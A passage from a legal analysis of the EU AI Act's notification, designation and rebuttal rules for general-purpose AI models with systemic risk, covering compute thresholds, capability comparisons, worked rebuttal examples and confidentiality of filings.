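Point (a) covers capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies", which the guidelines expect the Commission to specify in delegated acts. Article 51(3) has the Commission supplement the benchmarks "when necessary", which suggests that the condition already works without those acts. A defender of the threshold reading could still argue that nobody can show that a model meets the condition until the Commission adopts them, but the words "when necessary" make that argument weaker.

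Article 52(2) gives the threshold reading better support. It lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement", and under the guidelines, one argument it can make is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. That argument makes sense if "that requirement" means meeting the compute threshold. If it means having high-impact capabilities, the provider would be arguing that its model both has and lacks them.

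The purpose of the rules can support either reading. According to the legislators' reasoning on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, training compute is only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and 10^25 is an initial threshold that benchmarks should supplement. A developer that doesn't report a frontier model because its training compute was below the threshold defeats that purpose. However, the recital also says that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after release, and that the Commission can designate models to complement the threshold. On that view, developers report models that meet the threshold, and the Commission looks for capable models below it. But the Commission may not know before release that such a model exists.

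Legal certainty is the best argument for the threshold reading. Failure to notify can lead to a fine, and under EU law, rules that carry penalties should be clear enough for a firm to know in advance what they require. The phrase "match or exceed" has no accompanying test, margin or list of comparison models, and the standard keeps changing. The two-week deadline also needs a starting date. A developer can identify the day its compute estimate passed 10^25 FLOP, but can hardly identify the day its model became as capable as the most advanced models. Under the guidelines, a notification should also include a compute figure, but there is no equivalent figure for capability.

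The capability reading fits Article 52(1) better, but the Commission is more likely to follow the threshold reading. A developer that relied on the footnotes and then faced a fine could argue that the Commission had told it no duty existed. The Court of Justice could still adopt the capability reading in a later case.

The footnotes limit what triggers notification but not what puts a model in the upper tier. An efficient frontier model could therefore be in the upper tier, and its provider subject to all the duties that follow, without anyone having to notify the AI Office.

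If the Commission later found such a model, the provider's liability for the past would depend on which power the Commission used. Only designation for a missed notification applies retroactively, from the day the model met point (a). The Commission could use that power under the capability reading. Under the threshold reading, the provider missed no notification, so the Commission would presumably have to use Article 52(4), and the designation would not apply retroactively.

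This analysis assumes that the two footnotes are still current. Mayer Brown (2026) dates the publication of guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, and a revised text could have changed the footnotes. The year is probably an error, since the 2025 guidelines were published on 18 July 2025. A developer that relies on the footnotes in deciding not to notify should first check for a revised text.

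### Delegated acts and the search for a capability test

The Commission could settle much of the dispute by adopting a delegated act under which any model above a certain score on a named set of tests is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Exceeding that score would then be another trigger for notification on either reading.

No such act was in force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's text of Article 51 as of that date contains only the compute presumption, and the page mentions no pending proposal. The AI Omnibus did not change the compute threshold either. When the Commission proposed that package in November 2025, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that it missed the chance to raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025).

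Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, described an internal Commission document from February that de-prioritised the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. LexisNexis' summary of the same news, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities and adds that de-prioritised measures may or may not arrive this year.

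Most of the pressure on the compute threshold is to raise it. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter published a statement with it, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

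Raising the threshold would relieve developers whose models are large but unremarkable, but it would also leave more highly capable models below the threshold. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP that matched the best in the world would no longer fall under the presumption, and its developer would face the uncertainty that now affects developers below 10^25. The chairs also suggested exploring thresholds based on capability, which could address both problems.

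The Commission has some technical groundwork for that. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and published six of their studies in October 2025. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* addresses the missing test in point (a). *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* addresses the broader question of which models count as general-purpose. Another study proposes using changes in a modified model's behaviour to decide whether it is a new model. That could catch fine-tuning that has a large effect but uses too little compute to meet the one-third test. The remaining three cover compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and a model's reach.

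The studies informed the guidelines but have no legal force. The Commission still chose compute for the guidelines, though it calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability and says it may use other criteria later.

### Designation under Article 52(4)

Until there is a capability test, the Commission can bring in an efficient model by designating it under Article 52(4). Annex XIII to the Act lists what it must consider:

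- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the types of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each type
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use
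- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

The annex presumes that a model has high impact through its reach once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Unlike exceeding 10^25 FLOP, reaching that number does not automatically put a model in the upper tier. Reach is only one criterion on the list, and the Commission must still weigh the others and make a decision. The Act also does not require providers to report that they have reached 10,000 users.

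Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so no single item automatically determines whether a model is designated. However, in an answer about AI agents, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designation. Low training compute is one item in a developer's favour, but strong test results could outweigh it.

The Commission can amend the annex by delegated act, but if the February priorities hold, it will use the present list for some time. The list has no rule for weighing benchmark scores against the size of the user base. This gives the Commission room to deal with unusual models, but it leaves developers with little basis for predicting the result.

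### DeepSeek-V3 and a case from 2026

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the standard example of an efficient model near the frontier. It is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Entering all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model in the upper tier. Even if the true figure were 30% higher than the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24, it would be less than half the threshold. DeepSeek would have needed 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP of further training, twice the original amount, to reach the threshold.

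In its technical report, DeepSeek described DeepSeek-V3 as comparable to the leading closed models of the time. If that was right, the model had high-impact capabilities when it was released. The notification duty did not yet apply. If it had, DeepSeek would have had two weeks to notify the Commission under the capability reading, and its own publicity would have been evidence against it. Under the threshold reading, DeepSeek would not have had to notify, and it would have been up to the Commission to designate the model.

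A later release could have changed the answer. When the duty began to apply in August 2025, the chairs of the code's safety chapter were naming OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. A developer that first released a model equal to DeepSeek-V3 that month could fairly have said that a model at that level no longer matched the most advanced ones.

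Designation would have raised a separate difficulty because DeepSeek published the model's parameters for anyone to download, and a business that runs the model on its own servers need not register with the developer. The Commission could have counted customers of DeepSeek's paid service, but it might have missed many of the model's business users. The reach presumption works better for models that firms sell through accounts than for open models, even when the open models spread more widely.

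Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro raises a similar question. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that, according to Xiaomi, the model scores 46.3 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of rival open models at 45 and 44. That month, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in its strongest setting. If Xiaomi used less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, its model's status depends on how it compares with the most advanced models. It leads the listed open models but is nearly 12 points behind the overall leader. The Act's definition has no separate class for open models, so Xiaomi would have a good case that its model does not match the most advanced ones. That case would be weaker if "the most advanced models" included a wide group rather than the top few.

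### Choosing the comparison and the tests

A developer has to settle that question before it can assess its own model. Suppose the three models that everyone regards as the frontier score 80, 76 and 70 on a broad test, and the developer's model scores 72. The definition refers to the most advanced models in the plural, but does not specify whether a model has to match all of them, the average or the weakest. The chairs' figure of 5 to 15 providers suggests a small group, but it was a drafting assumption and does not bind the Commission.

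A cautious developer would compare its model with the weakest model on a short list. Before seeing any results, it would write down why it chose the models on that list. It should also repeat the comparison when it updates its model, because further training can close a gap that existed at release.

Recital 111 says that benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A high score in mathematics alone would not show that a model matches the frontier in general. But it would be unwise to dismiss an outstanding result in, say, cyberattack because the model's average across subjects is poor, since that capability might pose a systemic risk. Old tests are a particular problem because if every recent model scores 98%, many models well behind the frontier will too, and the test no longer separates them.

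Chance has a large effect on scores from small tests. If a developer's model solves 60 of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 50% to 70%. A frontier model's score of 68%, treated here as exact, falls inside that interval, so the developer cannot say with confidence that its own model is worse. With 400 tasks and the same success rate, the interval narrows to about 55% to 65%, which excludes 68%. The developer decides how many tasks to run, so one that would prefer not to find out how its model compares can run fewer.

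### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, with suitable prompts, tools, computing time and sometimes extra training. It can change the result of a comparison even when the model itself stays the same. If the model that solved 60% of tasks reaches 70% once it can run code and retry its failures, it has overtaken the model that scored 68%. Developers usually publish scores from well-prepared runs of their best models, so comparing those scores with a hurried run of one's own model biases the result towards "below the frontier". A fair comparison gives both models the same tools and budget.

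Skilled independent testers can also struggle to produce a single figure. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, uses a "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard them as robust. A developer with a stake in the result could pick the lowest of three figures and defend it as a published measurement. The record of a self-assessment should therefore contain every result and the assumptions behind each, so that others can see how the choice of figure affected the conclusion.

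### Deciding when the evidence is unclear

The developer then has to specify how sure it must be about whether the model matches the frontier. In the 100-task example, its best estimate of 60% is below the frontier's 68%, so the model is outside the upper tier under a rule based on the best estimate. The model is inside the tier under a rule that includes any model unless the developer can rule out a match with the frontier. The Act's definition does not specify which rule applies.

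OpenAI used both standards in turn for one of its own thresholds. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level in its policy on dangerous capabilities, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named the model OpenAI's first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. If a duty like Article 52(1) had applied to that threshold, notification would have been due on 21 August if the doubt of 7 August was enough to start the two weeks, or on 15 September if only the firm conclusion counted.

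Where a developer draws a threshold can matter more than any test result. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons, while CB-1 concerns known ones. Evidence that a model helps skilled people with dangerous work can be enough to meet one of these thresholds without settling whether the model meets the other. Anthropic had to judge for itself whether significant help meant that the model had crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

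OpenAI and Anthropic assess whether a model has reached a certain level of danger, whereas the Act's test is whether it matches the most advanced models, so a model can meet either test without meeting the other. In a year when no model could help anyone build a weapon, the best model would still have high-impact capabilities. A few years later, a cheap model well behind the frontier might exceed a company's danger threshold without meeting point (a), and the Commission would have to decide whether its impact justified designation. A developer can reuse the test results from its own policy, but a result below its own threshold does not settle whether the model has high-impact capabilities under the Act.

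### Forecasts under the code of practice

Under the EU's code of practice, each signatory sets tiers for systemic risks in its safety framework and estimates when it can reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The Future of Life Institute's text of the code allows the estimate to be a range of dates or a probability distribution, with the assumptions and uncertainties set out, and a signatory may draw on forecasts made with other providers. Signatories also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, for example after a given amount of training time or compute.

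Suppose a firm that already has a systemic-risk model expects a smaller one, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, to pass the firm's highest tier for cyberattack next spring. The firm would have to include that estimate in its framework, so the AI Office could learn of the jump in capability even if the threshold reading is right and no notification is due. But the estimate measures progress against the firm's own earlier models, so a firm that trails its competitors can pass its highest tier without coming near the frontier.

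The code also covers only its signatories, and its safety chapter is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models. A new company whose first model matches the frontier using a third of the threshold compute may have no framework and no forecast to file. It would have to conclude that its model is in the systemic-risk tier before these requirements applied to it.

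## Filing the notification and contesting the classification

A provider that concludes its model meets the condition must notify the European Commission, and can argue in the same filing that the model should stay out of the upper tier. Making that argument takes far more work than the notification, which is short.

### What the provider files

When the duty began in August 2025, the European Commission accepted notifications by e-mail to the AI Office. Providers must now use EU SEND, a secure online platform for sending documents to the AI Office. The platform is also used for other documents, including serious-incident reports and the safety frameworks of firms that signed the code of practice. A provider's authorised representative in the EU can file on its behalf.

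In its guidelines, the European Commission asks providers of models that meet the compute threshold to give their compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25. It also asks them to describe how they reached that figure, including any approximations they made where they lacked precise information. A firm planning the 16,000-chip run from the earlier example would report 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and explain the hardware method and its assumption of 40% utilisation.

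Two significant figures look more precise than the estimate is. With the 30% margin, a reported 2.3 × 10^25 is acceptable for any true total between about 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25. Rounding can also hide the reason for filing. An estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 becomes 1.0 × 10^25, which appears exactly at the threshold. The firm should therefore give the unrounded number in its description of the method.

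The Commission's page on EU SEND also mentions a template and an "Explanatory Notice". These are probably the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which concerns the summary that providers in both tiers must publish. The Commission does not appear to have published an equivalent for notifications, but in August 2025 it told providers that the AI Office had practical guidance on notifying. A firm should therefore ask the office for this guidance before filing.

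A firm could also miss the deadline on a formality. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, requires a qualified electronic signature, the most secure type under EU law, on documents sent digitally. The Commission treats a document as received on the day it acknowledges receipt, and as not received if it cannot open the file or verify the signature. The sender then gets a chance to fix the problem. The regulation's stated scope is model evaluations and fining proceedings, so a provider could dispute whether these rules apply to a notification, but one that files on the last day risks missing the deadline if they do apply.

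### Notifying with or without a rebuttal

A provider that sends only the compute figure and the method accepts that its model is in the upper tier. Under Article 52(2), a provider may contest this classification by adding a rebuttal in one of two forms.

The more natural argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to those capabilities, so a model without them cannot present such risks. This argument suits a firm that used a lot of compute but did not produce a leading model.

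The provider can also concede that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that its "specific characteristics" mean it presents no systemic risks. The guidelines give no example of a model that would succeed on this ground, and it is hard to think of one, because a model that matches the best models across a wide range of tasks would presumably share most of their risks.

Safeguards do not count as such a characteristic. If a provider trains its model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and closes the accounts of users who keep trying, the European Commission regards these measures as ways to reduce a systemic risk that the model still presents. They can help the provider meet its upper-tier duties, but to leave the tier, the provider would have to show that the model presents no systemic risks even without them. Otherwise a provider could use its safeguards to escape the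 duties that require it to maintain them.

Adding a rebuttal has drawbacks. The provider discloses much more about its model than a plain notification requires, and tells the regulator in writing that the model is well behind its rivals. The provider may also gain little. If the regulator accepts the rebuttal, it relieves the provider only for that model, so a firm that already has another systemic-risk model must still keep its safety framework and staff. The benefit is greatest for a firm with only one model above the threshold.

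A firm that might want to contest its model's classification should do so when it notifies the Commission, because Article 52(2) allows arguments "with" the notification and there is no set procedure for raising them later. The Commission says it may consider new information that the provider sends later, once it is available. That would let a firm file forecasts before training and add test results afterwards, but a firm that notified without a rebuttal cannot be sure that the Commission will consider evidence it sends later.

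### What the provider has to show

The provider bears the burden of producing evidence against the presumption. The European Commission's guidelines require arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, a phrase also used in the EU's Digital Markets Act. Article 52 requires the provider to "demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks. Calling a presumption into question sounds easier than demonstrating the opposite, but "manifestly" makes the test stricter. A provider whose case depends on a close reading of a few benchmark points would probably fail under either wording.

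The guidelines expect the provider to include what it knows about the model's capabilities, in the form of actual or forecast benchmark results. A forecast can come from a scaling analysis, in which the developer trains smaller versions of a model, measures how their scores rise with compute and extends the trend to the full size. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include anything else that bears on capability:

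- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the amount of training data, and how the firm selected and processed it
- the training techniques
- the types of input and output
- the tools the model will use and how much text it can handle at once

The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. This can disadvantage a provider that notifies before training, as most should. Suppose a firm notifies in March about a model it will finish in September, and forecasts scores equal to those of March's leaders. Rivals may well have surpassed those scores by September, but the model still counts as one of the most advanced because the comparison uses March's models.

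Even after a model's compute has triggered the presumption, the Commission considers how far the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP and how strongly it indicates that the model is among the leaders. A provider could therefore argue that exceeding the threshold is weaker evidence of frontier capability now that many models do so. The provider would still need evidence about its own model, because the rebuttal has to rest on that model's characteristics.

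### A worked rebuttal

A hypothetical firm plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which requires 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It has already trained three smaller models of the same design and tested them on a broad benchmark where the leading models score between 78 and 84.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | 28 |
| 10^23 | 38 |
| 10^24 | 48 |
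| 1.2 × 10^25 (planned) | 59 (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. The planned model uses 12 times as much compute as the largest test model, so its forecast score is:

48 + 10 × log10(12) ≈ 59

That is 19 points below the weakest leader. If the trend held, reaching 78 would take 10^27 FLOP, more than 80 times the firm's planned compute.

One benchmark is a good start but not enough. The firm should show a similar gap on several general tests and add results on cyberattack and biology. It should also explain why so much compute will produce such an ordinary model. Perhaps the design is old, the training data is poorly filtered web text, and the firm plans little reinforcement learning. Without such an explanation, the Commission might reasonably suspect that the tests understate what the model can do.

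The forecast also has to describe the finished model. The three test scores come from pre-training alone, so if the firm later adds reinforcement learning or lets the model run code, the finished model could score well above 59. A careful firm would estimate the effect of those additions in its filing and offer to send the real scores after training.

Several other arguments would do little to help the firm. Promising to block dangerous requests is a safeguard, and selling only to a few trusted customers limits distribution, but neither changes the model's capabilities. Ranking second to a single model would not help either, because the definition refers to the most advanced models in the plural. The firm could also weaken a good case by testing its own model without tools while quoting scores that rivals' models achieved with tools.

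The firm would probably have a persuasive case at 1.2 × 10^25 if its results were consistent. That total is only 20% over the threshold, and with a 30% error the true figure could be as low as 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

Suppose the firm instead plans to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The same trend gives a score of 65, still 13 points behind the weakest leader, but the firm's case is harder to make. The compute is five times the threshold, which the Commission counts against the firm, and even a 30% error in the estimate would not bring it below the threshold. The forecast is also less reliable, because it extends the trend to 50 times the compute of the largest test model, rather than 12 times. The Commission might ask why the firm would pay for four times as much training compute if it expected only six more points.

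*GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German magazine article, cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A firm that used more compute two years later, with better methods available, would need a convincing reason for its model being so far behind. Real test results would help its case more than any forecast. If the finished model scored 65 on a fair test, with similar gaps elsewhere, the firm could still contest the classification successfully.

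### While the Commission decides

Contesting the classification does not suspend the upper-tier duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition. But for a planned model, that moment may come weeks or months after the notification. If the firm in the example trains at a steady rate for 60 days, its model passes 10^25 FLOP at the end of day 50. If the Commission accepted the rebuttal before then, the upper-tier duties would never start. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so the firm has to be ready to comply by day 50.

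If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision. The provider can respond and has a right to see the Commission's file, except for confidential material. The final decision must include reasons. These rights come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The guidelines do not specify how long a provider has to respond. The Commission's implementing regulation gives firms at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, but that rule is for fining proceedings.

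If the Commission rejects the rebuttal, the model keeps the status it already had. For example, if the model met the condition in May and the rejection comes in October, the provider has owed the duties since May.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the upper tier and the duties end "from the moment" the provider hears of the decision, according to the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines. Acceptance therefore does not excuse earlier failures. In the example, a provider that won in October would still have owed the duties from May to October.

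Acceptance can also be temporary. The provider must notify the Commission again if it learns that the facts supporting the decision have changed or will change substantially, or that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. If the firm with the forecast score of 59 later added training that raised its model to 77, it would have to notify the Commission again, and the Commission could then reverse its decision. When the Commission accepts uncertain evidence, it can also set conditions for a future reassessment. It could presumably use these to require real scores after accepting a forecast. Even if the facts do not change, the Commission could later designate the model under Annex XIII.

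It is unclear when the duties would begin after a reversal. The guidelines state that the model then "becomes" a systemic-risk model, which suggests the duties run from the new decision. But the guidelines also call the new decision a rejection decision, and after an ordinary rejection the duties run from the day the model met the condition. The later date would be fair to a provider whose model improved after an honest filing, but far too generous to a provider that won with misleading test results.

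As of early October 2026, no rebuttal or decision on one was public, so nobody outside the Commission and the firms involved can yet see how the Commission applies these rules. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), campaigners said in late July that they wanted to press for active enforcement "before the first decisions". Mondaq's description of the information requests that followed in August mentions safety, security, copyright and training data, but not contested classifications. Some unpublished rulings may exist, because the Commission has been able to rule on rebuttals since August 2025 and Article 52 does not require it to publish the results.

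### Reassessment after a designation

A provider whose model the Commission designated under Article 52(4) has a different procedure for contesting the designation. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) describes contesting a classification and contesting a designation in the same sentence, but the two procedures differ in timing and in the evidence they require.

| | Rebuttal, Article 52(2) | Reassessment, Article 52(5) |
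|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those the provider notifies | Those the Commission designated using Annex XIII |
| When | With the notification | At least six months after the designation |
| What the provider must present | Substantiated arguments that the model presents no systemic risks | Objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation |
| If it fails | No set procedure for a second attempt | A new request after at least another six months |

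If the Commission designates a model on 1 October 2026, the provider can request reassessment from 1 April 2027. If the Commission reassesses the model and decides on 15 July 2027 to maintain the designation, the provider can make another request from 15 January 2028. Under Article 52(5), the Commission must take a request into account but may decide whether to reassess the model.

The provider cannot use this procedure to raise arguments it could have made against the original designation. A fall in the number of business users would count as a new reason, and the arrival of much more capable rivals might too, but a better analysis of old test results probably would not.

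A provider that fails to notify loses the chance to submit a rebuttal with its notification, although the Commission might still hear its arguments before deciding. If the Commission then designates the model because of that failure, Article 52(5) does not cover the model and the provider has no stated right to a later reassessment, which is a further reason to notify on time.

### The moving frontier

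One objection to this standard is that it lets old designs avoid the upper tier because other models have improved. Suppose a model that scores 78 in 2026 is among the leaders and enters the upper tier. In 2028, when the leaders score 95, another firm trains a model of the same design that also scores 78. Because the model uses the same compute, the firm must also notify, but it could argue convincingly that its model is no longer among the most advanced. The second model could help someone plan an attack just as much as the first could in 2026.

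The older model would not automatically leave the tier. Its provider could contest the classification only at notification, when the model was at the frontier, and only designated models are eligible for reassessment. Two equally capable models could therefore have different duties in 2028 because their providers notified two years apart.

The Commission can reply that the Act is meant to measure relative risk, since it defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A new model adds less danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Defenders have also had time to respond, for instance by fixing the software flaws that earlier models could find. A standard that rises with the frontier keeps the number of classified models small enough for the AI Office to examine each one closely.

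That reply works better for some risks than for others. Software companies can patch a flaw once someone finds it, but instructions for making a dangerous pathogen do not become safer when newer models become more capable. The reply also holds only if the older capability was already freely available. If the leading developers in 2026 offered it only behind strong safeguards, and the firm in 2028 publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download, the later release could add a great deal of risk.

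Designation under Article 52(4) covers part of this gap, mainly for older designs with many users. A model with few users and one dangerous skill would be harder to designate, although the Commission could weigh that skill heavily under Annex XIII.

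## What is published and what stays confidential

The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of the systemic-risk models, but nothing else about this process. The rest of a notification or rebuttal is not public unless the provider or the Commission releases it, and the Act's confidentiality rules limit what the Commission can release.

### The duty to publish a list

Article 52(6) of the EU AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's website, requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. It sets no deadline for the first version and does not specify what an entry should contain, so a list of model names alone would satisfy the wording.

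As of 4 December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published the list. On 25 October, its page on Article 52 linked to the guidelines but not to any list. In late August, the general questions in the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* did not mention one either.

The Commission probably has names to put on the list. Providers have had to notify it since August 2025, and in October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had sent requests about safety to about ten firms with the most advanced models. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, she also confirmed that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Mondaq notes that the Commission itself had not identified the recipients. A request for information does not classify a model, so her remarks do not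 establish which models belong on the list.

The Commission may hesitate to publish an early list because the Act's transition period for older models runs until August 2027. Such a list could include a model from September 2025 but omit a stronger one from June 2025. A short note at the top of the list could explain why.

The duty has no deadline, so it is hard to name a day on which the Commission broke the law. But the duty has applied for more than a year, and the Commission cannot keep a list up to date if it has never published one.

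### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* gives the text as it stood in mid-July 2026, with five interests that confidentiality should protect in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
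- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

The Commission has to consider, for each piece of information in a notification, whether releasing it would harm one of these interests, so the notification is not automatically confidential as a whole. An EU directive of 2016 sets the test for trade secrets. The information must not be generally known among people who work in the field, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A well-known fact does not qualify, even if the provider marks it confidential.

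Article 52(6) mentions only commercial interests, but the Commission could rely on Article 78 to withhold a detail for other reasons, such as security or an ongoing investigation.

Article 78 does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. The Commission may also share confidential material with regulators outside the EU if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it.

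The European Commission says that EU SEND keeps documents confidential. This protects them from outsiders but does not determine what the Commission may later publish.

### A notification, item by item

Most of the secrets in a notification lose their value when the model goes on sale.

| Item | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name | Plausibly secret, except for firms everyone knows are training such models | Public |
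| Model name | Plausibly secret | Public |
| Compute figure | Plausibly secret | Plausibly secret for closed models; often easy to calculate for open ones |
| Method of estimating compute | Plausibly secret | Mostly still secret |
| Architecture | Plausibly secret | General type publishable; details often secret |
| Benchmark forecasts (only with a rebuttal) | Plausibly secret | Less sensitive once people can test the model |
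| Planned release date (if the provider gives one) | Plausibly secret | Public |

Before release, a model's name may be sensitive as part of a launch plan. The provider's name is less sensitive if the firm is OpenAI or Google, because nobody would be surprised that it was training another large model. If rivals believed a firm had left the race, however, publishing its name would reveal that it was still training large models. After release, neither name can be secret. Firms that follow the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* record both names in its *Model Documentation Form*, which marks them for all three groups of recipients: the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers (firms that build the model into their own products).

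**Compute.** An exact figure can reveal something the provider has not published. For example, a provider might disclose that its dense model has 100 billion parameters but keep the amount of training data secret. If the Commission published a total of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and most of it went on pre-training, a rival could rearrange the usual formula:

D ≈ C / (6 · P) = (2.3 × 10^25) / (6 × 10^11) ≈ 38 trillion tokens

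If the provider has already published both numbers, as developers of open models often do, anyone can calculate the total compute. The description of the method is more sensitive than the total, because it can show how many chips the provider has, how efficiently it runs them and how much synthetic data it generates.

Stating that a model is a mixture of experts reveals little about its architecture, but publishing the detailed design could reveal the results of years of research. The European Commission's FAQ says that downstream providers must receive technical specifications that include the architecture and parameters. These details can remain secret if they are shared under a confidentiality agreement, but the claim to secrecy weakens as the number of recipients grows.

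A benchmark forecast lets rivals know early how good a product will be. Once they can test the product themselves, they no longer need the forecast, but the data behind it may still be valuable. In the earlier worked rebuttal, the firm's results for three smaller models showed that each tenfold increase in compute added ten points. A rival could use that trend to judge whether the firm's design was worth copying.

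The European Commission does not ask for a model's planned release date in its guidelines, but a provider may mention it in the filing or in later talks with the AI Office. A competitor that learned the date could launch its own model a week earlier.

### The case for a prompt list

Companies that modify other firms' models would benefit most in practice from knowing a model's tier. If such a company doesn't know the original model's compute, it needs the tier to work out its own limit. A company planning to use 10^24 FLOP would be well under the limit for a systemic-risk model but at 30 times the limit for any other. Providers give downstream firms technical documentation, but the Commission's FAQ does not list the model's tier among the things providers must tell them.

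Outsiders could also use a list to spot omissions. If a developer publishes an open model with 100 billion parameters and says it trained on 20 trillion tokens, anyone can work out that training took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and check whether the model is listed. This works less well for closed models, because outsiders rarely know the parameter and token counts.

A published list of notified models would help employees more than anyone else to spot a missing notification. An engineer may know that a training run passed the threshold without knowing whether the legal department notified anyone. If the model went on sale and never appeared on the list, the engineer would have a reason to ask. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel through which downstream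 providers can report suspected violations. People can already use these channels, but without a list they have little way of knowing that a developer failed to notify.

Publicity would also make it harder for a firm to stay out unnoticed. Customers and competitors could ask why a model that its maker advertises as the best available was missing, and a rival paying to meet the upper-tier duties would have good reason to complain.

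However, a model's absence from the list would not prove a breach, because the Commission might have accepted a rebuttal or not yet updated the list. Unless the list also shows accepted rebuttals, outsiders cannot distinguish a model that the Commission excused from one that nobody reported.

### The case for waiting

When the firm in the 16,000-chip example notifies in March, its model barely exists. Training ends on 8 May, and if testing takes three months, the firm releases the model in August. An entry published in March would give rivals about five months' notice, and the firm might still abandon the model.

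The Act probably does not require an entry that early. Article 52(6) covers models that are already in the class, and in March the Commission knows only that this model will meet the condition. Under the guidelines' interpretation, the model joins the class when its training passes 10^25 FLOP at the end of the month. Whether to list it is harder to decide between then and August. The upper-tier duties already apply, which favours listing the model, but its existence may still be confidential business information, which the Commission must protect under Article 52(6).

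Security is a good reason to keep unreleased models off the public list, because an early entry could reveal a valuable model's existence to thieves while the firm is still putting its defences in place. That reason is weak once a model is released, since potential thieves already know about the best-known models. Test results on cyberattack or biological weapons capabilities, however, can remain dangerous to publish after release.

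Firms may also tell the AI Office less if they expect the information to become public. This matters most for rebuttals, in which a firm has to explain why its model is worse than its rivals'. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes commercial confidentiality as constitutionally protected, so a firm could cite that protection if it challenged publication in court.

### A middle course

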